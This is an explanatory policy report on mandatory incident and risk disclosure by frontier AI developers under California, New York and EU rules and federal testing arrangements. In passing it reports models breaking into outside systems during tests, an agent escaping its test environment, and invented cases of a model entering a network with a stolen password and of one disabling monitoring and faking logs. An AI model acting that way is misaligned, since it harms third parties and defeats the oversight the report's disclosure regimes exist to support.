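# Mandatory disclosure by frontier AI developers and the capacity of governments to use it

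## What do governments need to know about frontier AI, and how can they learn it?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable AI models. Mandatory disclosure is their legal duty to tell public bodies about the risks of those models and about what goes wrong with them. California enacted such a duty in September 2025, and New York and Illinois followed. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. These duties exist because the companies know far more about their models than any government does. How useful a disclosure is to a government depends partly on what the company must report and partly on the agency that receives it, which may have few staff able to understand it.

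### Frontier models and the companies that train them

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* defines a frontier model as a large, general-purpose AI system that learns from a vast dataset and that people reuse across many applications. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. Laws define the term more precisely, by the computing power used in training. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), according to a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). California uses the same figure. Computing power serves as a proxy for danger because a company can count operations in advance but can't predict everything a model will be able to do. However, a smaller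 model with dangerous skills can fall below the threshold.

A frontier developer is a company that trains such a model. The American state laws put their heaviest duties on "large" frontier developers, which have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Companies that only use, license, host or build on someone else's model are not frontier developers. A hospital that uses a frontier model through a supplier therefore does not have to report as a developer, even if its staff are the first to notice a fault.

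### Why the developer learns first

A company can study and use a new model before anyone outside has access to it. Staff watch its performance during training, run structured tests on it, and ask specialists to provoke harmful behaviour (red-teaming). Employees often also use it to work on the company's own software. Most of what can be learned about the model's dangers first appears in this period, when outsiders see only what the company chooses to show them. After release, the public can observe the model's answers, but the company still holds the usage logs, the training records and the weights (the numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy and run).

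Companies usually discover dangerous capabilities in their own tests, for instance when a model finds unknown flaws in widely used software. Security failures, such as the theft of weights by an intruder or an employee, leave traces on the company's own machines. Unexpected behaviour can be even harder to see from outside. For example, hardly anyone but the developer could have evidence that a model had deceived the developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. One category of reportable incident in New York, reproduced in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, covers such deception when it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

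In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, Reuters). The victim of such an intrusion may well notice it before the developer does, but cannot easily tell that an AI model was responsible, which model it was, or whether the same model has broken into other systems.

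### The decisions that wait on this knowledge

Officials who learn of a problem may have to warn possible victims, order a fix, open an investigation or change the law, and these decisions require different information. To warn victims, officials need to know quickly who may be affected. If a model has broken into other companies' systems, a list of those companies is more useful on the first day than a full analysis a month later. Officials who want to order a fix need to know the cause and have some idea of whether the fault persists, and they also need the legal power to give the order.

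Investigators need evidence in its original form, such as logs, internal messages, and the exact version of the model. A company may overwrite some of this in the ordinary course of business, so evidence can be lost if a report comes late. Legislators work more slowly and need many cases, including near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not). Brookings describes California's law as a first step that uses structured transparency to build up evidence for later regulation.

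### Where the idea of reporting came from

Public databases of AI incidents existed before developers had any legal duty to report. The AI Incident Database holds more than 2,000 reports of tangible harm from AI systems already in use, but it leaves out near misses and anticipated risks. In 2023 several leading developers promised the US government that they would report their systems' capabilities and limitations. President Biden's executive order that year required developers to give the federal government information about training, who held the model weights, and red-team results. It initially applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on genetic sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state law still uses the 10^26 threshold.

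While that order was in force, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) set out three goals for reporting in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. The first is awareness of risk, because developers, officials and outside experts need to know when and how AI systems fail. The second is better industry practice. A developer that learns of another's failure can correct its own safeguards, and a developer that expects outsiders to check its safety claims has a reason to invest in safety. The third is visibility for regulators, who need information about the technology to choose sensible rules for it. The paper cites early drafts of the EU AI Act, which did not address foundation models, as an example of officials being caught off guard.

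These goals call for different recipients. Kolt and colleagues would send details of training and deployment only to governments, because competitors could exploit them. They would share information on risks and safeguards more widely, with independent experts and any developer that also submits reports. Government agencies would not all receive the same information either. A cybersecurity agency might be the better recipient for reports of a hacking capability, and a biosecurity agency for reports of a biological one.

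The paper is a proposal based on reasoning from aviation, healthcare and finance, and it does not measure whether reporting has made AI safer. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, itself a frontier developer, which may partly explain the framework's careful protections for trade secrets. The authors acknowledge that legally requiring companies to disclose safety test results could backfire, because some may test less rigorously and so produce less information.

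### The channels

Published documents are the most open way for governments to learn about frontier AI, because anyone can read them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish a frontier AI framework, which sets out how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Developers must also post a transparency report before they make a new model available. They may include that report in a system card, the long technical document that often accompanies a release (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). But the company chooses the wording, and a document published at release comes late if a danger arose months earlier.

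Voluntary agreements can give governments greater access to AI companies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Earlier 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continue in renegotiated form, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Developers often provide versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, which the state laws don't require. But companies can decline to take part.

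A notification is a short notice to a public body that something exists or has happened. For example, Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* describes a disclosure statement identifying the company, which a large frontier developer files with New York State before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model there. A mandatory report is a fuller account. The law fixes its trigger, content, deadline and recipient, and sets a penalty for failing to file, though how demanding the duty is varies a good deal between laws. California requires reports of critical safety incidents and, from large frontier developers, regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally.

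Officials can also gather information themselves, through inspection and testing. Inspection means entering premises or examining records, and Kolt and colleagues cite aviation, where regulators may inspect new aircraft technology in depth. Government testing means running the model. NIST's testing centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, added a classified assessment of hacking ability. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the government asks participating developers for up to 30 days of access to any model above a secret threshold, before the first outside partners receive it. The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but had still not published it on 10 September, according to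 CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Tests let officials assess a model without relying on the company's own account, but they reveal only what the testers thought to look for.

Governments can also learn from whistleblowers and the press. SB 53 strengthens protection for employees who report safety violations, according to the California Legislature's bill analysis (2025). An employee can reveal what a company would rather leave out of a report, but does so at some personal risk and often with incomplete information. Journalists relay company announcements to officials, along with accounts from people who will not speak on the record, but they cannot compel anyone to answer.

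### The public bodies

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency, runs a confidential portal through which developers and members of the public can submit incident reports. On its page about the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, Cal OES explains that the system is mandatory because, although many developers already published frameworks voluntarily, not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), Cal OES and the state's Attorney General may each pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Members of the public cannot obtain these reports through a records request. The Attorney General can take developers to court to seek penalties.

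In New York, the reports go to the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The RAISE Act creates an office inside the department that can write rules, now named the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). DIGIT can enforce some provisions against large developers, and the state's Attorney General can enforce others, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, six weeks before the Act takes effect.

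The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the testing centre at NIST. It began as the AI Safety Institute, and in autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Most documents still use the name CAISI. The centre is the industry's main federal contact for testing, but it cannot fine companies or compel them to submit models.

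The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. Unlike with CAISI, the law gives the Commission power to demand documents, evaluate a model, require corrective measures and fine the provider. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests models and studies their risks, relies on developers' cooperation, as CAISI does. NIST lists a joint pre-release test by the British and American institutes.

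### Receiving, understanding and acting

Kolt and colleagues set out what a government body needs before developers report to it: secure handling of information, technical competence, the resources and legal authority to respond, and independence. The list is useful because a government that receives a report may not understand it, or may understand it but be unable to act on it.

To receive disclosures, a government needs a legally authorized recipient, a secure channel and someone to read them. Security matters because a good report on a dangerous capability may also show how to exploit it.

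To understand incident reports, governments need people who can tell a serious event from a trivial one on little evidence. A New York report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement describing the incident", according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Interpreting such a statement can require knowledge of how models behave. When the company Scale AI, working with CAISI, put 600 chemistry questions with both benign and harmful uses to about 30 frontier models, the models answered most of the questions they had identified as risky. Scale sells testing services and has an interest in showing that governments need more tests. Still, an official who did not know of this finding might be wrongly reassured by a report that a model had recognised a chemistry request as potentially dangerous.

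To act on what they learn, governments need legal authority, staff and some freedom from pressure. CAISI's leaders were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials cited in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Critics fear the administration could soften or bury findings that displease the industry. Others expect the closer tie to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

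In the United States, different bodies hold these abilities. In California, Cal OES receives incident reports, while the Attorney General can seek penalties. CAISI has tested dozens of models but has no power to issue orders. New York's office is responsible for receiving reports, making rules and some enforcement, but it made its first full-time hire only in September 2026, as Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. California law allows but does not require Cal OES to share reports with the federal government, so a report could reach CAISI's specialists.

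## How does a mandatory report differ from a lighter notification?

A mandatory report requires a developer to explain what a notification would only require it to announce, but actual duties often fall between the two. The federal duty that President Biden created in 2023, for example, required only brief notice of computing clusters but a detailed account of safety tests.

### Eight attributes and five steps

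| Attribute | Light | Heavy |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | The company's own promise | A statute that binds every company above a threshold |
| Trigger | One fixed fact, such as owning a large cluster | A broad list of events, including near misses |
| Content | Name, place, date | Timeline, cause, affected parties, corrective action |
| Deadline | None, or the next routine filing | Hours or days after discovery |
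| Recipient | "Appropriate" authorities, unnamed | A named agency with a secure channel |
| Confidentiality | The company decides what to publish | The law says who may see the report |
| Power to ask for more | None | Questions, subpoenas, inspection, sworn testimony |
| Penalty | Damage to reputation | Fines for late, missing or false reports |

Six of these determine how demanding a duty is. Recipient and confidentiality affect a disclosure's usefulness more than how much it demands. A company may write more frankly if rivals and journalists can't read the result, but then outsiders can't check whether the agency did anything with it.

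The attributes also limit one another. A penalty achieves little if the company alone decides whether an event meets the trigger. A very short deadline rules out a full explanation, because finding the cause of a complicated fault takes more than a day or two.

Disclosure duties can be arranged in five steps, roughly from light to heavy:

1. Voluntary promise: Google writes in its safety framework that it aims to tell governments about certain risks.
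2. Bare notification: the 2023 executive order required the owners of very large computing clusters to report that the clusters existed, where they were and how powerful they were.
3. Incident report: California and New York require developers to describe critical safety incidents.
4. Periodic risk report: large developers in California send Cal OES regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use.
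5. Report backed by power to inspect: in 2024 the Commerce Department surveyed AI developers under a law that lets the government examine a company's records and premises.

The order is only rough, because an incident report due within two days can demand more of a company than a bland summary every few months.

### What companies have promised

In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, collected the companies' promises to governments. Google's promise applies if the company judges that a model has reached a capability level posing an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". Google then says "we aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities", provided that sharing would help make frontier AI safe. Google therefore decides whether the risk is material, whether its safeguards already deal with it,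 which information is relevant and which authorities are appropriate. The promise has no deadline and commits Google only to aim to share, so the company could keep it without telling anyone.

Anthropic's wording at the time was firmer. The company "will notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needs stronger protection than the ASL-2 Standard, one of Anthropic's graded sets of safeguards. An official could check that promise against the company's classification of its models. But the promise concerns how dangerous a model is and does not cover incidents.

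The institute found no similar promise from OpenAI, Meta or xAI, and no framework for reporting serious incidents at any of the five companies. OpenAI did tell the institute that it had incident protocols specific to AI safety and could withdraw a model update worldwide. These measures prepare the company to handle an incident, which is different from reporting one to a government.

Anthropic and OpenAI also published regular reports on hackers and propagandists who had misused their models. These reports are useful, but they cover other people's misconduct, and a company has less reason to publish what its own model did wrong. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had agreed through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to share information with each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, so rival companies could hear of a flaw before any government did.

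Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. The scores cover whole frameworks, of which disclosure is a small part, and they measure what companies wrote rather than what they do. Stelling and colleagues accept that some discretion may be sensible while the technology is so uncertain. However, a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so uncertainty can't fully explain the low scores.

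### Testing agreements with governments

CAISI's agreements with five developers are also voluntary, but much more specific. Axios reports that those with OpenAI and Anthropic are memoranda of understanding. According to NIST, the new agreements cover testing before and after release, allow testing in classified settings, and let evaluators from other parts of government take part. Google's framework offers governments "relevant information", whereas CAISI often receives the model itself with its safeguards reduced. A voluntary agreement can therefore give officials more material than a mandatory report would.

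These agreements are weaker between tests. NIST mentions information-sharing but no duty for developers to tell CAISI when something goes wrong. The public also learns little from the agreements at present. In November 2026 ABC News described CAISI as tiny and without a permanent leader, and said it no longer published its research.

Developers' cooperation with the UK AI Security Institute can also be extensive. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes the institute's July tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for which it switched off key cybersecurity safeguards and gave the models internet access. The institute counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. No developer had to report these, because they happened in the institute's own tests. But a developer that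 disliked the resulting publicity could withhold its next model from the institute.

### The federal duty of 2023 to 2025

The United States briefly had a federal reporting requirement. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose it. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct and question industry for national defence.

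The text in the Federal Register (2023) required developers to report on training, model weights and red-teaming "on an ongoing basis". They had to cover planned training as well as current work, and explain how they protected the training and the weights. The red-team results had to include tests of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, could find and exploit software flaws, or could copy itself.

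The duty on computing clusters was a bare notification. It applied to machines in a single data centre, joined by very fast networking, that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would pass the order's threshold for a reportable model, 10^26 operations, in about twelve days. Officials could therefore learn even from this bare notice who was able to train a frontier model, and where.

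Under the order, the government would have learned what a company was training and how its models performed in tests, but the order did not specifically require companies to report incidents in which a model did harm or escaped its controls.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent out a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported the new requirement three days later. In September the bureau proposed that companies report every quarter on what they had done in that quarter and what they planned for the next six months (Federal Register, 2024). The law firm Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* explains that companies would also have to answer the bureau's questions. Officials could then follow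 up on a vague report.

The Act also lets the president issue subpoenas, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony, and the bureau was using authority delegated under it. This made the federal duty one of the heavier reporting requirements. But the bureau had to justify the duty by the needs of national defence. Its proposal explains at length why military suppliers need reliable AI models, and why the government must know whether those models are secure enough to build into weapons and intelligence equipment. It addresses wider public safety only where that overlaps with defence. The bureau would have kept all submissions confidential.

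President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, according to the legal news site Mondaq. The reporting duty required extensive information and came with substantial follow-up powers, but the president could withdraw the instruction behind it on his own. A state law such as California's is harder to undo because the legislature would have to repeal it.

### What replaced it

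The administration put no mandatory duty in its place. For more than a year, federal officials relied on CAISI's agreements and on whatever companies chose to publish. According to Mondaq, policy shifted in 2026 after models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber proved able to find and exploit serious software flaws on their own.

President Trump was due to sign an executive order in response on 21 May but rejected the draft hours before, reportedly after David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, raised concerns. Trump signed a reduced version on 2 June, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The law firm Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order explicitly does not authorize licensing, preclearance or permits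 for AI models.

The voluntary testing framework that followed in August is hard to assess against the eight attributes because the administration has kept its text private. Nolan's sources said it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks, but that nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The June order lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models qualify, using tests that may be classified. Several officials from different agencies share the review. The framework appears to omit open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

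Timing matters most for disclosure. Officials reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, so the government may not see a model until the developer's staff have used it for months.

On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Under the accord, these teams and auditors are to report to the board committee. As Mascellino describes them, none of the layers involves a report to a public body. President Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

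### One event at each step

An invented case shows how much the choice of duty matters. On 10 January, a developer discovers that an unreleased model, while doing an internal coding task, used a stolen password to enter an outside software firm's network. The model read some files but changed nothing. The firm lost no money and has not noticed the intrusion.

If the developer has made only a voluntary promise, the government may never hear of the break-in. Under wording like Google's, managers could reasonably decide that the model posed no unmitigated risk to public safety, since they blocked its network access that afternoon. Under wording like Anthropic's, the company might have notified officials months earlier that the model needed strong safeguards, and would not have to notify them again after the break-in. CAISI might know from its own tests that the model was good at hacking, but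 not that it had hacked anyone.

The bare notifications that governments have required would add very little. Officials would learn from a cluster notice where the developer's computers are. A notice triggered by an event would help more. With a three-day deadline, an official would know by 13 January that one of the company's models had entered an outside system, and whom to call. The official would not know how the model got in or whether there were other victims, and the company could decline to say.

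Whether the developer must file an incident report depends on the reporting threshold. If the law counts only death, injury or large financial loss, the developer files nothing. If unauthorised access is enough, the developer would have 2 to 15 days to report, depending on severity, under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary. The report would then arrive between 12 and 25 January. It would name the affected firm and set out the chain of events, the model's part in it, the developer's corrective actions and, as far as the developer knew it, the root cause. The developer would send updates every four weeks until it had resolved the incident. Officials could warn the software firm in January, and by spring they might understand why the model had used the password.

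A quarterly risk report would come after 31 March, at least 80 days after the discovery. That is too late for a warning, but officials would see the event alongside the company's other test results and its plans. They might notice that the company intended to give the same model wider network access in May. Or the report might omit the event. Commerce's 2024 list had no heading for incidents, only a general one for other information on safety and reliability, so a company could have given the break-in one line or argued that it did not belong there.

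Powers to inspect would let officials test what the company had told them, though officials would not learn of the incident any sooner. They could subpoena the server logs and question the engineers under oath to find out whether the model had tried the same password elsewhere or copied any of the files. This might take several more weeks and would need people who can read such logs.

### The case for light duties

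The most obvious objection to heavy reporting duties is their cost. Under the 2024 proposal, a company that had ceased to meet the criteria would still have had to file seven quarterly reports confirming that nothing had changed. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to the use of computing thresholds, which make a company report because its model took a lot of computing to train, whether or not the model is dangerous. Supporters of heavy duties can reply that confirming "no change" takes little time, and that companies able to pay for 10^26 operations can afford a compliance team. This reply is persuasive for the largest developers, but less so for a small laboratory that crosses the threshold once. It also ignores the time the agency must spend reading the reports.

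Heavy reports also collect secrets in one place. A file that describes several companies' training plans, their protection of model weights and the dangerous abilities they have found would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. The Commerce Department promised confidentiality, but that does not stop a hacker from stealing the file. An agency can reduce the danger by asking for less in writing and examining the most sensitive records on the company's premises. This requires the power to inspect, so a heavier duty could be safer in this respect.

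A third objection is that companies may look less hard for problems if they must report what they find. Kolt and colleagues raised this about safety tests, and it applies equally to monitoring. In the invented case, the developer learned of the break-in only because someone was checking what the model did on the network. Lawmakers can respond by requiring companies to look for incidents as well as report them. The EU Code requires signatories to watch media reports, research papers and incident databases for serious incidents, and to give users and third parties a clear way to report them. A company can still do these things half-heartedly, and an agency would struggle to prove that it had.

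Finally, companies that fear a fine may report everything. An agency with a handful of staff could then miss a serious incident among hundreds of trivial ones. For a small agency, this is probably the strongest objection, and a larger fine would make the problem worse.

A voluntary arrangement can still be burdensome in practice. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the August testing framework a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more burdensome than the Biden administration's approach. A company that needs the government's goodwill may not feel free to refuse a request, and it can't easily contest rules that the government won't publish. A short statutory duty with clear terms might burden companies less than such an arrangement.

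### The case for heavy duties

The main argument for heavy reporting duties is that companies will disclose selectively if they can choose which events to mention, when, and in what words. Officials can't correct for this because they don't know what a company left out. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a think tank, judged the existing arrangements insufficient because technical expertise remained in a handful of companies while the government was "playing catch-up".

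By the end of September 2026, Mascellino could list disclosures about models that had reached outside their test environments from three of the accord's six signatories: Anthropic (four cases), Meta and OpenAI. Outsiders could not tell whether the other three had had no such incident, had failed to notice one, or had noticed one and kept quiet. If reporting were mandatory, keeping quiet would be an offence, so a developer's silence would be some evidence that it knew of no incident.

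Voluntary disclosure also puts candid companies at a disadvantage. A company that admits to a break-in by its own model invites bad headlines, lawsuits and worried customers, while a rival that says nothing avoids them. If this continues, companies will learn to say less. Requiring all developers to file the same information about the same kinds of event removes much of this disadvantage.

Those who prefer light duties can reply that three large developers disclosed embarrassing incidents though no federal law required it. Nolan reported that Meta's disclosure came a week after Anthropic's and involved the same type of mistake in setting up a test, according to Irregular, the outside company responsible for the faulty set-up. The first announcement may have led others to check their own tests. This is evidence that voluntary disclosure can work for a time, but it does not show how many incidents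 went unannounced, or that companies would be as open about an incident that no outsider could discover.

A badly designed legal duty can penalise candour too. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own safety framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A company can more easily violate a framework that makes precise promises than one that promises to act "as appropriate". Lawmakers can limit this effect by writing the required content into the law and by punishing companies for concealing incidents rather than for having them.

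### Many short notices, few full accounts

A law can require a short notice of many events and a full account of only a few. Much of this disagreement rests on the mistaken assumption that a duty covering many events must also demand a lot of detail about each one.

Officials save time if developers send a short notice of every event and a full account only on request. As an invented example, suppose developers have 200 reportable events a year, including near misses, and an official needs 40 hours to study a full account of each. Studying them all would take 8,000 hours, a year's work for about five people. If officials instead read a one-page notice of each event, at half an hour per notice, and asked for full accounts of ten, they would need 100 hours for the notices and 400 for the accounts. One official could do that in about a third of a year. Companies would also save time because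 they would write fewer full accounts, and they would hand over fewer secrets because a one-page notice need not explain how to repeat an attack.

The notice still has to contain enough for an official to decide which events need a full report. It would probably be enough to give the date, the model, the kind of event, the outside parties affected, whether the problem continues, and the name of someone who can answer questions. The notice should be due within days, because its main use is to let officials warn people and ask the company to preserve its logs. The agency also needs the legal power to demand the full account. Without that power, a broad duty to notify leaves officials with 200 brief descriptions and no right to learn more about any of them.

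Companies may try to exploit such a system by describing serious events in bland terms. An agency can discourage this by requiring a full account of every event above a certain severity, and of a few others picked at random, much as tax authorities audit some ordinary returns. If the developer in the invented case had written only "brief unauthorised network access, resolved", a random check could still lead officials to the stolen password.

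## What must developers report under American state laws?

California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report safety incidents, but few events qualify and the reports can be very short. In the invented case, the developer whose model used a stolen password would probably not have to report the break-in to any of the three states, because it injured nobody and the model deceived an outside firm rather than its own developer. The three states also require regular summaries of the risks from internal use. Officials could learn much more from these, although the laws let the companies decide almost entirely what to include.

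### Whom California's law covers

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The law, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to anyone who has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. Developers must count the computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original training run, so a company can become a frontier developer by continuing to train a model that began below the computing threshold.

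Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents. Large developers must also publish a framework and send summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The $500 million revenue test includes affiliates' revenue, so a small laboratory counts as large if its parent company has enough revenue.

But the penalty clause applies only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it. The New York and Illinois penalty clauses have the same limit. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for the Assembly's final debate, quotes three business groups that objected to judging developers by size. They pointed to the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small firm with an influential model. The governor's expert working group had also warned against this. The business groups' objection supports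 a broader law, although they also wanted lighter duties.

### Four kinds of critical safety incident

All three states define a critical safety incident as any one of these:

1. **Weight theft with injury.** Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
2. **Catastrophic harm.** Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
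3. **Loss of control with injury.** Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. **Deception of the developer.** A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It does so outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.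 A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form.

The statute does not make clear how much harm the catastrophic-harm category requires. Suppose an unsupervised model attacks a payment network, costs the network's users $200 million and injures nobody. The developer could argue that a catastrophic risk materialises only when losses pass $1 billion. An official could answer that the attack posed a catastrophic risk because it could foreseeably have cost that much, and that the $200 million loss is harm resulting from that risk. The developer makes the first decision about whether the incident must be reported.

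Only the deception category can apply before anyone suffers harm, and all of its elements must be present. For example, a model doing ordinary coding work might switch off part of a monitoring system and write false logs to hide the change. The model would be deceiving its developer to defeat monitoring, outside a test for deception. The developer must still decide whether the episode demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, and it could conclude in good faith that a clumsy attempt by a weak model does not. The exception for tests covers only those designed to elicit deception, so a model that deceives its developer during a hacking test could still trigger a report. These distinctions became important in practice after the Hugging Face intrusion in 2026.

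The definition leaves out some events that officials would want to know about. If a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of a company's best model, the theft is reportable only if someone is hurt as a result. That harm may come months later, and nobody may connect it with the theft. A developer that discovers a dangerous new capability in its own tests also has no incident to report, even though the legislature's stated reason for incident reporting was to help government respond when "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. Officials must rely on transparency reports, which come at release, and internal-use summaries to learn about such capabilities.

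SB 53's whistleblower protections use a slightly wider definition, which includes theft of model weights that causes only property damage. This definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but it doesn't affect what companies must report.

### The report and its deadline

A developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. The law does not define discovery. It could mean the day an engineer finds false entries in a log, or the day, perhaps weeks later, when the company's lawyers conclude that the event qualifies.

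If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. The authority need not be Cal OES. This deadline applies only to events that already meet the definition of a critical safety incident. For example, if a company learns that its model helped a user prepare a poisoning planned for tomorrow, SB 53 does not clearly require a warning, because no harm has yet occurred and the model has not deceived its developer.

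The report has four required parts:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- "a short and plain statement" describing it
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model

A developer could meet these requirements in a paragraph. It need not name the model, identify victims, explain the cause, or say whether the problem continues. It may amend the report if it learns more, but does not have to. Cal OES must review every report from a developer, but the act gives it no express power to question the company, demand logs or inspect premises. The California report resembles the one-page notice that would suit a small agency, but the act does not expressly let Cal OES demand a full account afterwards.

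The business groups complained that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days, and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations before facing a penalty. But 15 days seems ample for the initial filing, because the law does not require an analysis of the cause, and a developer can describe what it knows in a few sentences and amend the report later.

Cal OES may choose not to review reports from members of the public. Even so, a security researcher or a company that has suffered an intrusion could use the portal to alert the state to something a developer has missed or withheld.

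### Who may see the reports, and what silence costs

California exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblowers' reports from its public-records law. The legislature reasoned that all three may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

Cal OES and the Attorney General must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security before sharing an incident report with other public bodies. The clause on sharing does not mention internal-use summaries, which Cal OES must restrict to staff with a specific need to know. An official who found a worrying passage in a summary might therefore hesitate to show it to a federal specialist who could judge it better. The clause also does not mention other countries' governments.

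From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, with the information anonymised and aggregated. So few companies train frontier models that even modest detail could identify one of them, which may lead Cal OES to write in very general terms. If the report lists no incidents, that will mean only that Cal OES reviewed no incident reports from developers, and model weights could still have been stolen that year.

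The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, depending on its severity. Violations include failing to report an incident, failing to send a required document, and failing to follow the company's own framework. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for counting as large, the maximum for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue. That may deter a careless omission, but a company could lose far more by admitting to a serious incident.

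### How lawmakers narrowed the California and New York bills

SB 53 followed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom then convened the working group, which published its final report in June 2025. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, presented SB 53 as a way to carry out the group's recommendations.

Lawmakers narrowed the new bill substantially on 5 September 2025, a few weeks before Newsom signed it. According to the California Legislature's analysis, the amendments limited certain categories of critical safety incident to incidents that result in harm. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They removed assessments of internal-use risk from the public disclosure requirements and had companies send confidential summaries to Cal OES instead. Other amendments raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100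 million to $500 million, dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

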